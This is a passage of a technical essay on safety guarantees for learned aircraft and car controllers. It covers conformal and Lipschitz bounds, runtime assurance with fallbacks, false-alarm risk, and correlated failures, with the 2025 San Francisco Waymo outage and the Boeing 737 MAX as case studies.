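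Suppose a drone's clearance was measured as 3 metres, accurate to within 0.2 metres, in a wind of 6 metres per second, and each extra metre per second of wind is assumed to reduce clearance by at most 0.5 metres. At 8 metres per second, the drone has at least 1.8 metres of clearance, and some clearance is guaranteed at any wind speed below 11.6 metres per second. If the maximum reduction is actually 0.8 metres, the guarantee holds only below 9.5 metres per second, and the calculation is wrong to include speeds between 9.5 and 11.6.

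A Gaussian process replaces the fixed slope with a probability distribution over functions. Fitted to data, it gives a best estimate μ and a spread σ at each input, and μ − βσ serves as a lower bound on the margin. For one exact measurement and a common choice of smooth functions, the spread at distance t is

σ = s·√(1 − e^(−t²/ℓ²)),

where s is the spread before any data and ℓ is the distance over which the function typically varies. At a distance of ℓ, the spread is already 80% of s, and at 2ℓ it is 99%. Further away, the measurement has almost no influence and the bound comes from the prior assumption alone. If the analyst assumes a value of ℓ that is twice the correct one, the calculated spread at the true ℓ is 47% of s instead of 80%.

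Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller on a running machine and are meant to try only safe settings. The safety proof requires a particular value of β at each step. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations used a convenient substitute, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, such substitutes led to significant violations of the bound even in fairly easy cases.

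A valid β depends on a limit on the function's norm, which measures its size and roughness. Engineers currently can't reliably derive this limit from what they know about a machine, and setting it too low caused significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend basing safety only on a Lipschitz constant, which can come from physics or a detailed simulation, and a limit on measurement error. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applies their method to a car's controller. The guarantee is deterministic if the Lipschitz constant and the error limit are correct.

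Data can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too low, but not that it is high enough. The steepest slope between any two exact measurements never exceeds the true constant, so an estimate taken directly from the data is too low unless the measurements include the steepest part. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) considers estimating this constant about as difficult as estimating the norm.

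Smoothness is plausible for wind, weight or speed, but much less so for a camera network. A small change in lighting can make the network mark a runway corner on a taxiway instead, which makes the position error jump. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between a meadow and a desert so that the network's error grows in proportion to it.

### Correcting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't require conditions in service to resemble those during calibration. It adjusts a threshold after each step based on the latest errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses it in ACoFi, the filter that reacted too late in the slippery zone.

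ACoFi starts with a learned safety value for the proposed action. It subtracts a margin based on earlier overestimates and switches to a learned safe policy if the result is too low. After the next image arrives, it calculates the value again. If the new value is lower than the margin allowed for, the step counts as an error. The filter then updates its current error level αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η·(α − errorₜ),

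where α is the target, η is the size of the adjustment, and errorₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. An error lowers αₜ, which makes the margin larger. If αₜ falls to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over, so no further error can occur until αₜ has risen again.

Adding up the updates over T steps and rearranging gives

average error = α + (α₁ − α₍T₊₁₎)/(ηT).

Since αₜ cannot fall below −η, the average error is at most α + (α₁ + η)/(ηT). Huriot and colleagues used a target α of 0.2 and an η of 0.05. If α₁ is also 0.2, the bound is 0.2 + 5/T, or 25% for a run of 100 steps.

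The proof holds for any sequence of inputs, however unfamiliar. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument because the filter observes the result after each step and the limit doesn't apply to any particular step. Errors can also cluster, because each one lowers αₜ by only 0.04. After a long period without errors, αₜ may have risen to 1, and up to 25 errors in a row can then occur before the safe policy has to take over. For an aircraft, those could be the last 25 images before touchdown.

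An error here also means that a learned safety value was too high, which can happen without a crash. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and don't certify the safe policy. They assume that errors in the learned value tend to accompany real danger.

In a simulation, training used a car with constant speed, and testing added random changes in speed and steering. Without a filter, the learned value was below its limit on an average of 17.8 steps per run, though this count doesn't measure actual collisions. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced the count to 3.4 steps, and ACoFi, which adjusts the threshold, reduced it to 2.4. In a harder task with fixed obstacles and cubes that the car could push, the same count per 1,000 steps was 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and 20 with ACoFi at a target of 10%. The car reached 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, compared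 with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 without a filter.

### The assumptions compared

A developer can check some of these assumptions in service, but usually only for common inputs or after an error has occurred.

| Assumption | Guaranteed bound | Can it be tested in use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Failure probability at an unseen input ≤ 1 | Nothing to test |
| New hazards are exchangeable with n calibration hazards | Average share of hazards missed ≤ δ, if n ≥ 1/δ − 1 | Partly. Labelled hazards from service can reveal a change, but rare kinds may not appear among them |
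| Density ratio of inputs known, outcomes for a given input unchanged | Average share of hazards missed ≤ δ after weighting | Partly. Unlabelled inputs help to check the ratio, but only labelled ones can reveal changed outcomes |
| Total variation distance ≤ d | Failure probability ≤ p + d | Rarely. Estimating d is impractical for images, and differences near 10⁻⁹ take billions of cases to detect |
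| Density ratio ≤ C | Failure probability ≤ C·p | Only for inputs common enough to count. An input absent from calibration refutes any finite C |
| Both input distributions known, fallback fails with probability ≤ r | Failure probability ≤ p + r·d | Partly. Logs show common inputs, and tests can bound r |
| Lipschitz constant L and measurement error ≤ E | Margin ≥ m₀ − E − L·distance | One way only. Measurements can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough |
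| Gaussian process with a valid limit on the function's norm | Margin ≥ μ − βσ, with a stated confidence | One way only. A violation can show that the limit is too low |
| The result of each step is observed before the next decision | Average error ≤ α + (α₁ + η)/(ηT) | Yes, by counting errors in the learned value. The link to real failures needs separate evidence |

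## Falling back to a safe action and the risk that adds

The guarantees in the previous section mostly limit how often a monitor accepts something dangerous, but they don't cover what happens after it raises a flag. In the inequality, the fallback's failure probability r multiplies both the false-alarm rate a and the frequency of unfamiliar landings u. A monitor that flagged every landing would miss nothing, but the aircraft would be only as safe as its fallback.

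### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a component that nobody can fully verify, as long as verified components can detect trouble and take over. The best-known design is in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. ASTM International, an industry standards body, first approved the standard in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active. Its committee wrote it for unmanned aircraft, although parts of it may suit crewed ones.

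The standard's name for the unverified component is the "complex function". Four verified parts surround it:

- An input manager checks that sensor readings are in range and consistent with each other.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the complex function's output, with a trigger threshold.
- A recovery function, which is the fallback, keeps the aircraft within fixed limits.
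- A switch passes on the commands of either the complex function or the recovery function.

The trigger threshold lies inside the limits, so the fallback has some margin to act before the aircraft reaches them. After a flag, the aircraft may return to normal, in which case the learned controller takes over again, or it may stay safely under the fallback. If it leaves the limits, the whole system has failed, even if the monitor raised the flag as designed.

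One of the standard's examples is the ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force uses on F-16s. The complex function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When a crash into the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes over and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

ASTM requires designers to work out where the protection applies. This coverage is the set of situations that at least one monitor and at least one recovery function can handle:

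coverage = (situations the monitors cover) ∩ (situations the recovery functions cover).

If each covers 95% of the situations an aircraft will meet, the overlap may be as small as 90%. Designers must also ensure that nobody uses the system outside its coverage. That is feasible for a monitor that compares altitude with a terrain map, but one that evaluates camera images may again encounter conditions that nobody listed.

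This is commercially attractive because a developer could improve the complex function after certification without repeating most of the approval. Regulators have been cautious. When the committee wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. Cima and colleagues state that EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition as an acceptable means of compliance. They would assign a high assurance level to a neural network, its filtering and its monitor for unfamiliar inputs as a group, and would not lower that level just because a fallback exists. They leave open whether later work could justify some credit for the fallback.

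### Taxiing along a centre line

An early demonstration used a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by finding the runway's centre line in camera images. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace added conventional monitors that each estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line (*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2020). The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation, another finds the line by edge detection, and a third adds up measured accelerations when neither of the others is available.

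The third monitor works only for a short time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The software therefore starts this monitor from the best available estimate and selects whichever monitor has the highest confidence.

A contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt, depending on where it would come to rest. Slowing down helps because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and may avoid a needless stop on the runway. A separate monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, but Cofer uses it only to help the aircraft resume after an intervention.

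To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They checked the aircraft's position, so they did not need to detect that the afternoon light was unfamiliar. For this hazard, the miss rate m depends on the accuracy of the position estimate, which engineers can measure without listing every kind of image. But the demonstration covered only a few deliberately bad cases and gives no failure rate.

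### What the architecture takes for granted

Cima and colleagues accept that this design can work where it is feasible, but they object to using it as a general substitute for evidence about the network because it depends on several assumptions that may be false.

Falling back assumes that there is a safe state and that a simple controller can reach it. Braking to a standstill is simple, but a stationary aircraft on an active runway or a stationary car on a motorway may be in more danger than a moving one. Other airlines and air traffic control may also not tolerate frequent stops. An aircraft with the runway camera can usually climb away from a bad approach, which is a good fallback until it is close to the ground. After climbing away, it still has to land, and if it returns to the same desert runway, the monitor will probably flag the next approach too. So r must include the risk over the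 rest of the flight, including the risk of running short of fuel.

The architecture also assumes that recognising danger is easier than performing the task. Cima and colleagues point out that in landing and traffic detection, noticing a vehicle on the runway or another aircraft nearby is itself a hard perception task. If a monitor has to be that capable, they expect engineers to get a more reliable system by putting the complexity into the main function instead. Cofer also questions whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network.

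Runtime assurance can give good protection against some failures of a network and none against others, depending on the hazard. A monitor can keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway with only a rough estimate of its position, whereas the network needs a precise one to steer smoothly along the centre line. Terrain doesn't move, so a map and a position are enough to avoid it. But Cofer's position monitors could not prevent a collision with a lorry parked on the centre line.

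Another premise is that verified parts remain safe when combined. Cima and colleagues warn that switching between controllers can introduce behaviour that is hard to analyse, and they cite Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture. The comparison is loose, but switching does create problems. Control can alternate rapidly between the two controllers, or the new controller can start with a sudden movement. The 2021 edition of F3269, approved after Cima and colleagues had finished their project, requires designers to prevent harmful transients and to measure the delays from sensor input to completed recovery. It also advises them to prevent frequent switching. These provisions make the problems harder to overlook, but designers still have to solve them.

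Even a perfect monitor doesn't make the network fail less often. If the network fails on half of all approaches and the monitor catches every failure, the fallback has to handle that half.

### Keeping a fallback within reach

A fallback available at one moment may be unavailable a second later. Suppose a taxiing aircraft moves at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If braking starts 1.5 seconds after the network's error, the aircraft travels another 15 metres first. If the planner kept only 25 metres clear, the aircraft would hit an obstacle at the end of that distance at almost 8 metres per second, even though both the monitor and the brakes worked.

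Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone designed a planner to avoid this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and then plans again. Their version uses learned perception to pursue the task, but it accepts an action only if a fallback plan that doesn't need the perception system will still be available afterwards. The planner allows for perception errors up to a fixed size, and a monitor with a conformal threshold detects when the errors exceed it. They tested the planner on a simulated taxiing aircraft.

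This partly addresses the concern that no safe state may exist, since the vehicle enters only situations from which the planner can find a way out. The method can't create a way out where none exists, and an aircraft must eventually commit to landing. The guarantee also requires the calibration cases to represent the conditions in which perception fails.

SODA-MPC (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, 2024) normally plans a car's motion to avoid the path that an ensemble of neural networks predicts for a pedestrian. If the networks disagree too much, the car avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. At 2 metres per second, that area is a circle with a radius of 6 metres after three seconds.

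The conformal threshold in SODA-MPC, like the one in UNISafe, limits only false alarms, and the car doesn't switch to its fallback if the networks agree on a wrong prediction. If the car is already close when the networks start to disagree, there may be no path around the larger area it must then avoid. A planner would have to keep such a path open in advance, as fallback-safe planning does.

In the later paper *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues use a fast detector to flag an anomaly and a slower language model to choose the response. The planner keeps several fallback plans available until the language model has finished. This helps when the best response depends on the situation, but it makes the choice of fallback rely on another learned component.

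### Switching too early

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) found in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that handing control to the fallback earlier may not be more cautious, at least when the fallback is itself a learned policy.

Their simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while another comes towards it. The ordinary controller drives straight ahead without avoiding anyone. As in UNISafe, a learned value function V estimates the safety margin that a learned safe policy could keep. The researchers compared V with what happened when the safe policy actually drove from 10,000 recorded states, and used the overestimates to set a correction q by conformal prediction. The filter hands over to the safe policy when

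V(predicted next state) − q ≤ 0.

A larger q therefore makes the filter switch earlier. The team trained five such filters, which differed only in their random starting weights, and combined them into an ensemble. A violation means colliding or leaving the road. The table gives the results of 50 trials each, with q set for a nominal error rate of 6%.

| Filter | Correction q | Violations | Violation rate |
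| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 23 | 46% |
| Member 3 | 0.87 | 1 | 2% |
| Member 4 | 1.04 | 2 | 4% |
| Member 5 | 1.16 | 3 | 6% |
| Member 1 | 1.61 | 4 | 8% |
| Member 2 | 2.37 | 11 | 22% |
| Ensemble, safe policy chosen again at every step | – | 2 | 4% |
| Ensemble, safe policy kept until the danger passes | – | 3 | 6% |

The violation rate among the five members rises with the correction. Tabbara and colleagues think member 2 switched to its safe policy too often and too early. That policy was trained on situations in which the ordinary controller was about to cause an unavoidable accident. With the correction, it took over far from other cars and the road edges, where it had little training and may have acted unpredictably.

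This explanation is plausible but unproven. A large correction also means that V was often too optimistic, so member 2 may have had a worse policy. The researchers also varied the correction within each filter. They expected earlier switching to reduce violations, but found no steady decline. They give the small number of trials as another possible reason. Running thousands of trials with one fixed policy and changing only the threshold would settle the question.

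The ensemble's results fit their explanation. It hands over control only when all five members classify the next state as unsafe, so it is the least likely to switch in any given state, yet its violation rate was below the members' average of 8%. It also hands control to the member with the highest corrected margin, which may account for some of the improvement.

The conformal correction doesn't protect against this problem. Its guarantee assumes that the states the car meets in use resemble those used for calibration, but the researchers collected the calibration states without the correction. Adding the correction changes when the car switches, which changes the states it reaches. They therefore ran the complete system again from randomly chosen starting states and counted the failures. With the better of the two ensembles, the system failed in 2 of 50 trials, which gives a 95% upper confidence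 bound of 12% on the failure probability.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and it waited in place until someone answered.

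This fallback works well if requests are rare. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports few difficulties in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A total of 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The count includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, so it doesn't measure how many cars were waiting at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but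 it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Officials identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third car. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new rides didn't quickly clear the streets.

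None of these delays would appear in the crash rates that support Waymo's safety record. An estimate of r for a car that stops in the road has to include harm to people waiting for an ambulance.

The failures were also linked, because all the cars depended on the same remote staff. Suppose 20 workers each handle one request a minute. At 15 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 30, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. The fallback would look reliable in tests on ordinary days, and multiplying the failure probabilities of individual cars would greatly underestimate the probability of widespread gridlock. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who helped each car separately might not be able to clear the jam.

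Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as an extra precaution when its fleet was small. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send requests less often. It also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had changed its driving software, given hotline staff more training and begun to prioritise urgent problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it has per car, or when it would increase capacity.

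These changes should help in another power cut, but other events can also leave many cars needing help at once. Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. San Francisco's mayor then asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. SFMTA had already asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet and joint exercises to test them.

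### Estimating r where flags occur

To estimate r for the landing system, an analyst records the aircraft's state whenever the monitor raises a flag. The record should include height, speed, wind, fuel, nearby traffic and any faulty equipment. The analyst then draws states at random from these records and runs the fallback from each one, in a simulator or a controlled flight test, until the aircraft lands safely or fails. If all of n independent runs succeed, r is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, provided the simulator is accurate enough.

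Tests that start from ordinary states can make r look much too small. Suppose climbing away fails 2% of the time when it begins just above the runway and almost never when it begins higher up. If only 1% of randomly chosen starting points are that low, the tests give an r of 0.02%. But if 40% of real flags occur that low, r is 0.8%, forty times higher.

Tabbara and colleagues came close to this procedure in their tests. They first ran the safe policy from one random state in each recorded run, but a handover may not have occurred in most of those states. They then tested new, complete runs and let the filter switch as it would in use. These tests bound the failure probability of the whole system, including cases in which the filter never switched. To obtain r, an analyst would keep only the runs with a handover and count how many of them failed.

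The bound on r also depends on the mix of flagged states. Suppose 5% of all landings are false alarms and 0.1% are unfamiliar landings that the monitor catches. Of 3,000 flagged states chosen at random, only about 59 would come from unfamiliar landings. If every test succeeds, r is at most 0.1% for the whole mix but could be as high as 5% for unfamiliar landings. The lower figure is valid only while the mix stays the same. In an event like the power cut, most flags suddenly come from unfamiliar conditions, so the analyst needs a separate bound for them. If the fallback depends on shared staff, runways or radio channels, the tests should also include many simultaneous flags.

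Testing alone can't show that r is low enough for an airliner. If 1% of landings trigger a false alarm and the limit is 10⁻⁹ per landing, r must be at most 10⁻⁷ even if every other term is zero. Showing this would take about 30 million fallback tests without a failure. A simple fallback with no learned parts has an advantage because engineers can calculate its equipment failures from service data and verify its software by the usual methods. A learned fallback, like the one in the overtaking study, lacks that advantage.

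### Why false alarms add risk

Each false alarm switches control from a controller that would probably have landed safely to a fallback that may fail. Developers often count only the lost availability, as in the runway detection experiment.

Suppose one landing in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. An engineer can choose between two settings of the same monitor:

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
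| --- | --- | --- |
| False-alarm rate a | 1% | 10% |
| Miss rate m | 10% | 5% |
| Missed unfamiliar landings, u·m | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fallback failures on unfamiliar landings, u·r | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Fallback failures after false alarms, a·r | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Total, leaving out p | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |

Without the false-alarm row, the stricter setting appears to halve the risk. With it, the estimated risk is about five times higher. If r stays the same, a stricter setting lowers the estimate only when

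u × (reduction in m) > r × (increase in a).

Here the fallback would have to fail less than once in 18,000 uses for the stricter setting to be worthwhile.

In practice, r may change with the threshold. An earlier flag often gives the fallback more time, which lowers r, but it can also start the fallback in situations that its designers never tested. An engineer who changes the threshold therefore has to collect new flagged states and measure r again.

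## Checking a finished estimate for errors that give no warning

Once an analyst has measured the fallback, all five quantities in the inequality have values. The analyst can add up the terms in a minute, but needs much longer to find out whether the total is too low. The worst errors leave crash counts and flag rates looking normal, so an operator can rely on a bad estimate for years.

### An invented estimate for one automated landing

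All the values in this example are invented. A developer runs 3 million simulated approaches without a failure, which bounds p at 10⁻⁶. The monitor flags 1% of familiar landings (a = 0.01), and the fallback fails at most once in 1,000 uses (r = 0.001). One landing in 1,000 is unfamiliar (u = 0.001), and the monitor misses 5% of those (m = 0.05). The inequality then gives

P(failure) ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵,

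or about one landing in 16,000. Missed unfamiliar landings account for 81% of the total, because the estimate counts each of them as a failure (g = 1). The table shows what happens if a learned estimator replaces that 1 with 0.02, or if g stays at 1 but unfamiliar landings are ten times as common.

| Version | p | a·r | u·m·g | u·r | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As stated | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
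| g = 0.02 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| u = 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest total is 40 times the lowest, and the 3 million simulated approaches are equally consistent with all three.

The false-alarm rate, a, is the easiest input to support. If the monitor flags 80 of 10,000 familiar landings, a is at most 0.96% with 95% confidence. The value of p applies only in the simulator, to the software release the developer tested and the mix of conditions the simulator produced. Popov's criticism of pooled mileage also applies here, since 3 million approaches in mostly easy weather can hide a high failure rate in hard weather.

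Supporting a value of 0.001 for r takes 3,000 fallback tests from flagged states without a failure. Only about 260 of those states would come from unfamiliar landings, so r could be as high as 1.2% for them. Using 1.2% in the last term raises the total to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, a tolerable correction.

The miss rate is harder to support. To show that m is at most 5%, the developer needs 59 unfamiliar landings that represent those met in service, and all of them must be flagged. If one landing in 1,000 is unfamiliar, collecting them takes about 59,000 landings in normal service. The developer could instead review that many randomly chosen landings and bound u·m directly. If none was both unfamiliar and unflagged, the bound would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the 5% came from staged desert approaches and deliberately dirtied lenses, it applies only to those conditions.

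Nothing in the example supports g = 0.02. Supporting that value would take about 150 missed unfamiliar landings without a failure, or 3 million landings in service.

Combining the bounds also lowers confidence in the total. If each of five bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 25%. To claim 95% confidence in the total, the developer needs 99% confidence in each bound, which raises the number of simulated approaches from 3 million to 4.6 million. A Bayesian analyst has to recalculate the worst prior for the total, since the worst prior for one term may be optimistic for the total.

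### When the controller and the monitor fail together

Whether the controller and the monitor tend to fail on the same inputs matters only when g is below 1. When g is 1, the estimate already counts every missed unfamiliar landing as a failure.

Suppose the learned value of 0.02 is right on average over all unfamiliar landings. Multiplying it by the miss rate gives 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 as the share of unfamiliar landings on which the controller fails and the monitor misses it. That multiplication assumes the controller is no more likely to fail on the landings the monitor misses than on those it catches. Without this assumption, all anyone can say is that both events together can't be more common than either one alone:

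P(controller fails and monitor misses) ≤ min(0.02, 0.05) = 0.02.

In the worst case, every controller failure occurs on a landing that the monitor misses, and the controller fails on 40% of those landings. The term then rises from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the total rises from 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

There are good reasons to expect something close to the worst case. The controller and the monitor often use the same camera, so a smear on the lens affects both. They may also share training data or even a network. For example, the maze filter couldn't respond to a block that the world model had discarded, and the box monitor had nothing to check when the network found no runway.

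The best-known measurement of shared failure comes from ordinary software. Schemes that let several versions of a program vote assume that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

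The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed.

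The published counts for pairs of programs from different universities show how much the overlap varies.

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures counted | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 | 71 |
| 8 and 25 | 323 and 97 | 0.03 | 94 | 97 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 1,149 |
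| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 | 260 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so the two failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, about a thousand times as often as multiplying those rates predicts. Other pairs failed almost independently. The individual rates don't show which pairs' failures will overlap.

Reading the code wouldn't show how often the programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight cases made more than one program fail because of it. Another shared mistake, in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did.

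Students wrote the experiment's programs, which all solved one problem and were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. They conclude only that reliability may be lower than if the versions failed independently, not that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the technique objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the technique has become popular again because language models write programs cheaply. Versions written by one language model may well share more mistakes than those written by 27 students.

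Networks trained on the same images have even more in common than programs written from the same specification, so it would be rash to assume that a learned controller and a learned monitor fail more independently than those programs did.

A developer can expose the problem by counting the approaches that the controller fails on and the monitor also misses. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated unfamiliar approaches the controller fails on 20 and the monitor misses 50. If the two errors were independent, the expected number of approaches with both would be one. If 12 approaches have both, the best estimate of the term is 0.001 × 0.012 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, twelve times the product of the separate rates. The developer can also deliberately damage the shared parts, such as by smearing the lens or delaying the clock, and see whether the controller and the monitor fail together. Aviation's failure rates are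 too low for counting to be practical, as Butler and Finelli showed for voting programs, so the safe choice is to use the smaller of the two rates.

A shared cause can also make the fallback more likely to fail when other parts of the system do, as in the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of cars relied on the same remote staff.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and assumed pilot reactions

A false premise can also make an estimate too low, even if every later calculation is correct. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The system involved had no learned components, but the error in its safety assessment could occur with any controller that relies on a human fallback.

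The system was MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. Boeing added it because the new aeroplane's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. When a sensor reported a high angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

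According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's safety analysis rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". On the scale for large aeroplanes, a major failure condition is allowed to occur about once per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Consistent with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the unintended movement and counter it at once with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

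Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but the test left out the cause of the failure. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the control column and noticed the nose drop. On the accident flights, the cause was a faulty angle-of-attack reading, higher than the other sensor's by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The faulty reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither the simulator test nor the stabiliser safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these warnings.

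On the Lion Air flight, the system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they didn't fully reverse. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, eventually switched off the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched it off too, but the aeroplane was still badly out of trim, and the motor was apparently on again shortly before the crash. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none of the responses matched the assumptions. In the NTSB's announcement, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between what certification had assumed and what crews faced when several alarms sounded at once.

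A short calculation shows how much depended on the assumptions. Suppose unintended activation occurs at the rate permitted for a major condition, and a share h of crews fail to recover. The crash rate is then 10⁻⁵·h per flight hour, which is below 10⁻⁹ only if h is below one in 10,000. At that limit, there would be two crashes for every 20,000 unintended activations, on average. The severity rating had already taken h into account, so nobody had to write down or defend a value for it.

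In the invented landing estimate, the corresponding input is r. If the fallback is a pilot who takes over and climbs away, r = 0.001 means that at most one pilot in 1,000 fails to do this correctly. If one in ten fails, the total rises from 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.15 × 10⁻³, about 19 times higher, without any change in the data on the network or the monitor.

The test that exposes such a premise starts from the cause. For the landing system, the developer would feed in images from a dirty lens, let every resulting alarm sound, and use crews who don't know what is coming. Testing r = 0.001 this way takes 3,000 such sessions without a failure. Recalculating the estimate as if the premise were false takes far less work. With no credit for the fallback (r = 1), the total is 0.011, nearly 180 times the original, so the premise needs its own evidence.

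The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and then require manufacturers to use them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

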